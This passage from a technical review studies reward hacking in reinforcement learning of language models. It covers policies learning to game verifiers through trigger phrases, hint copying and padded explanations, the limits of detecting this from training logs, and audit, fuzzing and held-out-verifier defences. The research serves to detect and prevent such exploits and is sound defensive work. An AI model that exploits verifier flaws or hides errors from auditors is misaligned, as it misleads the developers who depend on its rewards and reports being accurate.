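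Selective strong verification would detect such a change through its random checks and raise the upper threshold. But its guarantee covers only the average over all decisions, so it could accept many wrong answers in one subject and few in another and still meet its target. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest thresholds that depend on the question as future work.

Retries also weaken any gate, because each new answer is another chance to accept a wrong one. In the MATH experiments, the system sampled new answers until it accepted one or ran out of attempts. The error rate per answer can then be on target while the error rate per problem is several times higher for problems the model can't solve.

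Training the policy on the score can do more damage than either. Suppose the system accepts 400 of every 1,000 answers because they score above 0.9, and 380 of those are correct. One of the 20 wrong answers opens with a phrase that always gets a score of 0.99 from the verifier. If training makes the policy open half of its answers with that phrase, and those answers are all wrong, the system will accept about 700 of every 1,000 answers, of which only 190 are correct. The share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 95 to 27 per cent, although neither the verifier nor the threshold has changed.

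The random checks in selective strong verification would eventually push the upper threshold above 0.99, and nearly every answer with the phrase would then go to the strong check. The system could still meet its error target in the long run but would lose most of its savings. The basic version of conformal selective acting lacks this protection because it never withdraws approval from a threshold that was once safe. Khosravi and Huo's live experiments didn't test this danger because they updated the model on answers that had passed the exact check and never rewarded it for a high confidence score.

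## Auditing a verifier before and during training

Random strong checks reveal a routing system's mistakes because they add information that the verifier's score doesn't contain. Training also needs outside information, because a run's logs record which answers the verifier accepted but not which of those were wrong.

### What the training record can't show

Moya and colleagues proved this limit using their split of a policy's answers into correct answers, wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and rejected answers. They first ask when training raises q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Each gradient points in the direction in which a change to the policy's parameters raises that probability fastest. Then q grows exactly when

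(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so an error that has already spread tends to keep spreading.

In one simulation, the first term started at −1 and the squared distance at 4, which puts the tipping point at q = 0.25. When q started at 0.1, acceptance and correctness both improved. When it started at 0.5, acceptance rose while correctness fell throughout. When it started at 0.3, correctness improved for a while and then declined.

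A policy can improve even as q rises. If acceptance rises from 60 to 80 per cent while q rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the share of correct answers grows from 54 to 64 per cent. That share falls only when the rise in q outweighs the gain from higher acceptance.

This analysis assumes that the verifier stays fixed and never rejects a correct answer, and that training follows the exact gradient smoothly rather than in noisy steps. The condition also applies only to the current policy, so growth at one moment doesn't guarantee growth later.

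The training log alone cannot show whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers. Suppose two worlds have the same verifier, initial policy and random choices, but some accepted answers are wrong in only one of them. At every step, the policy samples the same answers in both worlds, receives the same rewards and changes in the same way, so the two logs are identical. A monitor that reads only the logs must therefore raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither.

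A KL penalty can't guarantee fewer errors without a loss of correct answers, even if we know that some accepted answers are wrong, because it uses only the policy, the reference model and the verifier's rewards. Moya and colleagues show this by constructing two worlds in which the correct answers in each are the accepted errors in the other. Any adjustment that suppresses errors in one world therefore suppresses correct answers in the other. Allowing false rejections doesn't remove this limit.

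The result rules out a guarantee that holds whatever the task requires, but some monitors can still be useful. Someone who knows what a maths answer should look like can tell that something is wrong when a policy answers "{" to every problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an auditing agent that flagged all six hacked runs in one study without information about the judge. Detection is harder when the hack depends on meaning. In another study, showing a language model ten attempts at once raised its average F1 at detecting artificial coding hacks from 0.45 to 0.63, but its scores for hacks that depend on meaning stayed between 0 and 0.4.

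### Correcting the update with audited answers

An audit shows whether an answer the verifier accepted is correct. From the errors found, Moya and colleagues estimate the direction of parameter change that makes accepted errors more likely, and subtract it from the training update. If each accepted answer has a one in four chance of being audited, they count each error found four times to account for errors in the answers they didn't audit.

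The policy produces correct answers and accepted errors with the same parameters, so this subtraction can also make correct answers less likely. The main method, projected audit correction, avoids this by removing the part of the correction that lies along the reward gradient. At that moment, acceptance keeps growing at the same rate, so any drop in accepted errors must be matched by a rise in correct answers. The proof assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the policy produces and that the correction is stronger than the verifier's pull towards errors.

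The experiment tested the method with Qwen2-0.5B on a task in which the model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last two of the 12 digits in the answer. Each prompt also contained a hint that had the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always earned the reward. The table shows averages over five runs of 20 rounds each.

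| Training method | Accepted answers audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

With a quarter of the accepted answers audited, the projected method needed only about 72 audits per run. Projection helped early on but made little difference to the final result. After five rounds with full auditing, the policy was right 85.0 per cent of the time with projection and 65.6 per cent without it.

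The experiment made the errors easy to find. Moya and colleagues had deliberately shown the model examples of copying the hint, so more than half of the accepted answers were wrong from the start. If only one accepted answer in 1,000 contained an exploit, 72 random audits would find none 93 per cent of the time. The experiment's audits were also always correct, whereas audits by a human or a stronger model may not always be.

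### Choosing which answers to audit

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies how to allocate a limited number of strong checks during GRPO. It tested Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems and Qwen2.5-3B on number puzzles, starting from policies that already hacked in about a quarter of their rollouts. On LeetCode, across three seeds, auditing the groups with the fewest accepted answers first suppressed hacking with half the labels.

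The advantage formula may explain why this works. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts gets an advantage of +2.65 if the verifier rejects the other seven answers in its group, but only +0.38 if it accepts six of them. Removing the first kind of error therefore prevents a much larger update toward a wrong answer.

The paper also discusses what reward a caught hack should receive. Suppose a verifier gives 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and the only two of eight answers that pass are hacks. The hacks get advantages of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If an audit lowers the hacks' rewards to 0, all eight advantages are 0 and the group contributes no policy gradient. If it lowers them to −1, the advantages reverse exactly and training pushes the policy away from the hacks. In general, the reward that reverses the advantages is 2b − a, where a is the reward for passing and b the reward for failing.

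Gupta and Joshi report a similar benefit from choosing carefully which problems to label when the policy's own majority answer serves as the reference. Correct labels for 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not if they chose them at random.

### Measuring selection error before training

A developer can also check a verifier for problems before training starts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tests this on a task where a program can compute the true reward for every rollout. An access-control policy allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and whether a message contains credentials. The model receives the decision and explains it by citing features. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program can find every smallest set of features that determines the decision.

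The exact process reward is the F1 score of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that matter, and recall is the share of a sufficient reason that the explanation covers. If an explanation cites eight features and only three of them matter, but those three are enough to settle the decision, precision is 0.375, recall is 1 and the reward is 0.55.

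The experiments compared this reward with seven faulty verifiers. Before training, an audit uses the verifier to score prepared explanations, including faithful ones, incomplete ones and ones padded with every feature. Selection error is the probability that the verifier gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, with ties counting as half. The signed gap is the verifier's average score minus the average true reward, so a positive gap means the verifier scores too high on average.

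For each verifier, the researchers then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps. The model started with a true reward of 0.731 on 96 held-out cases. Where the table gives two final rewards, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Treats related features as the same | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
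| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Checks whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |

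The sufficiency verifier gives full marks to any explanation that cites enough features, with no penalty for extra ones, so the policy learned to cite more than it needed. In the first run, the verifier's average score on held-out cases reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 during training, but the explanations got shorter, so monitoring length alone would not have revealed the problem.

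Checking only the decision failed for a different reason. Nearly every rollout stated the decision correctly and earned the same reward, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The policy trained with the language model as its verifier did about as well as the one trained with the exact reward. The language model was the only learned verifier in the comparison, and the researchers trained with it only once.

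They conclude that optimistic verifiers do 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same amount of ranking error, but this ratio depends on how they count the error. They multiply selection error by the share of steps that changed the policy, which lowers the error counted for verifiers that often give every answer the same score. Without this adjustment, a straight-line fit of damage against error in the same runs has a smaller slope for the optimistic verifiers, mainly because the decision-only verifier made many ranking errors but seldom changed the policy. The verifier that ignored precision and the one that misread features had almost equal selection errors and did similar damage.

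The direction of the result replicated better than its size. The researchers rebuilt the training code in PyTorch and varied the model, numerical precision and other settings. Training with the sufficiency verifier gave a lower final true reward than training with the exact one in all ten comparisons, and by more than two standard errors in seven. But the reduction was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally. Adapter size, numerical precision and longer training did not explain why it was smaller. The selection errors in the table come from an audit done after the original training runs, so only the replications tested whether the audit could predict training results.

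The evidence is also limited to models with at most about 4 billion parameters and to one narrow task, explaining decisions based on a fixed list of features. The researchers also converted 14 real access-control policies into the same format. Training on these changed little, because the model already explained them well and all the answers in a group often received the same reward. In a separate test on five real policies, the model that had learned to pad got the highest overall score, 0.779, compared with 0.728 for the untrained model, because it found nearly every relevant feature, which outweighed its low precision.

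The audit could detect padding because the researchers had included padded explanations among the test cases. It cannot detect an exploit that is missing from them.

### Searching for false acceptances with fuzzing

Fuzzing tests a program by generating many unusual or malformed inputs to find ones it handles wrongly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers for maths answers, software commands and short programs. The method alters answers to ordinary tasks, for example by adding a contradictory result or hard-coding the outputs that the visible tests expect. It then runs a loose and a strict verifier on every answer. An answer that the loose verifier accepts and the strict one rejects is a candidate exploit.

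Ray's deliberately faulty verifiers accepted 83 per cent of the wrong maths answers, 87 per cent of the wrong commands and 56 per cent of the wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none. Adding checks one at a time to the loosest maths verifier, which accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers, showed which repairs mattered. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the number accepted to 28. A check for contradictions caught no more, and a tighter numerical comparison caught the remaining 28.

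When the search drew from a fixed pool of answer templates, it found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 maths trials and 98 of 100 command trials. The pool already contained many exploits, so a policy that has to invent them would usually need more queries.

A verifier can also have a low false acceptance rate because it can't parse the answers. In a test of existing software, a tool called jsonschema accepted none of the 80 wrong commands, but it couldn't parse any of them, so the result gives no evidence that it can recognise a well-formed but wrong command. Ray therefore recommends reporting both a verifier's error rates and how many answers it can process.

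These were small rule-based verifiers, mostly with planted bugs. A learned verifier has no strict version to compare with, so a developer has to check it against known wrong answers, human judgments or a stronger model. Fuzzing also doesn't show which errors a policy will find during training. For example, Huang and colleagues' fake answers fooled some verifiers that caused no trouble in training.

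### Refreshing the verifier during training

No audit before training can cover every answer that the policy will later produce. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, collect new expert judgements as the policy changes. In the basic version, they repeat three steps:

1. Train the policy against a proxy until the expert's score starts to fall.
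2. Stop and have the expert grade answers from the current policy.
3. Update the proxy with those grades and resume training.

A stronger language model served as the expert. In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 graded them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI alignment research and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the plans. The proxy started as the same model as the policy. Each method's result is reported as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which used roughly 100,000 expert grades.

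| Proxy reward | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric rewritten from expert feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's written grading, less data | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's written grading, more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

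New rubrics stopped helping after the first update, and for the research plans they did no better than the original prompt. Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse, so when using rubrics they checked the expert's score on about 100 answers every 50 steps. The fine-tuned proxies were more robust, so Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the expert's score to fall.

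The most relevant result for scalar verifiers involves a proxy that learned only from the expert's scores. It used as much data as the largest fine-tuning run for stories, but the policy over-optimised it within 200 steps of every update. With a proxy that had learned from the written feedback, the policy could train for 800 steps between updates. Written feedback may help a proxy learn which features make an answer good, which a score alone doesn't identify.

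Ye and Benton judge a proxy without a full training run by comparing the advantages it gives a set of rollouts with those the expert would give. If a small update changes each answer's probability in proportion to its proxy advantage, the expert's score should rise when the two sets of advantages are positively correlated. Measuring the correlation takes about 1,000 expert grades. The better of two similar proxies usually had the higher correlation, but the expert's score sometimes fell even when the correlation was positive. The correlation declined as training went on.

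Each method had only one or two runs, and the tasks have no objectively correct answer. The expert's score also defined success, so a policy that fooled the expert would have appeared to improve.

### Keeping one verifier out of training

A developer who wants to know whether training worked needs a check that the policy hasn't trained against. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o in this way. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay about detecting misaligned AI systems, illustrates the reason with two ways of looking for a French speaker. One person asks people to translate a phrase, and the first to succeed does speak French. Bob's method, which is like using a verifier as the reward, is to put up a poster promising a million pounds to the first person to ask him for it in French. The first passer-by gets the translation from ChatGPT and takes the money, so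 Bob doesn't learn whether they speak French.

The essay also considers the objection that a held-out check may be too weak to help. If only 1 per cent of models are aligned and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes has only about a 2 per cent chance of being aligned.

A stronger reply is that training on a proxy can make good outcomes more common, even if it ruins the proxy as a test. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing run is sound are

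odds before the test × (pass rate of sound runs / pass rate of unsound runs)

Suppose 20 per cent of training runs produce a sound policy, and a held-out verifier passes 90 per cent of sound runs and 30 per cent of unsound ones. About 43 per cent of the passing runs are then sound. If the developer instead trains on the verifier and every run passes, the test no longer provides any information. The developer is still better off than with the held-out verifier if this training raises the share of sound runs to 60 per cent, but worse off if it raises the share to only 30 per cent.

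When the verifier is held out of the reward, only 42 per cent of runs pass, so a developer needs about 2.4 runs on average to get one that passes. A developer who can pay for only one run therefore has more reason to put a good proxy in the reward.

A developer with two verifiers can train on one and hold out the other. The study of reasoning judges suggests choosing two that make different mistakes. Repeated use also makes the held-out verifier a less reliable check. For example, picking the best of 16 runs by its score is a form of best-of-n, though it involves far less search than training on the score.

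### What to measure and report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol based on problems in the studies they surveyed. Its main measurements, with the reason for each, are:

- The verifier's version and settings, including how it extracts the final answer. Four configurations of widely used maths verifiers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the same set of correct, reworded answers.
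- False acceptance and false rejection rates on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training. With one weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong grew from 39 to 65 per cent during training. Sample size matters here: an audit of 300 random accepted answers that finds no errors shows only that the error rate is probably below 1 per cent.
- Results on adversarial answers, and how often the verifier returns no valid verdict. Simple patterns fooled some generative verifiers in up to 77.9 per cent of cases, and ordinary accuracy figures can leave out missing verdicts.
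- A trusted reward recorded next to the training reward. In one run that used majority answers as labels, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps while the training reward kept rising.
- The final checkpoint as well as the best one, from several random seeds. The best checkpoint can hide a later collapse, and one seed can miss a failure that occurs in half of all runs.
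- The share of problems solved within several attempts as well as at the first. In one study of self-generated rewards, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6 per cent of problems and gained only 0.7 per cent, yet first-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.
- Results for more than one model family, on test questions newer than the models, with random rewards and format-only rewards as baselines. Some Qwen models improve on older benchmarks even when the reward carries no information about correctness.
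- The accuracy of the rewards themselves when the policy's majority answer serves as the label. Early in one run, only 37 per cent of the labels were correct but 92 per cent of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong label.
- An audit of the reference labels. About 20 per cent of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset for training process reward models, are wrong.
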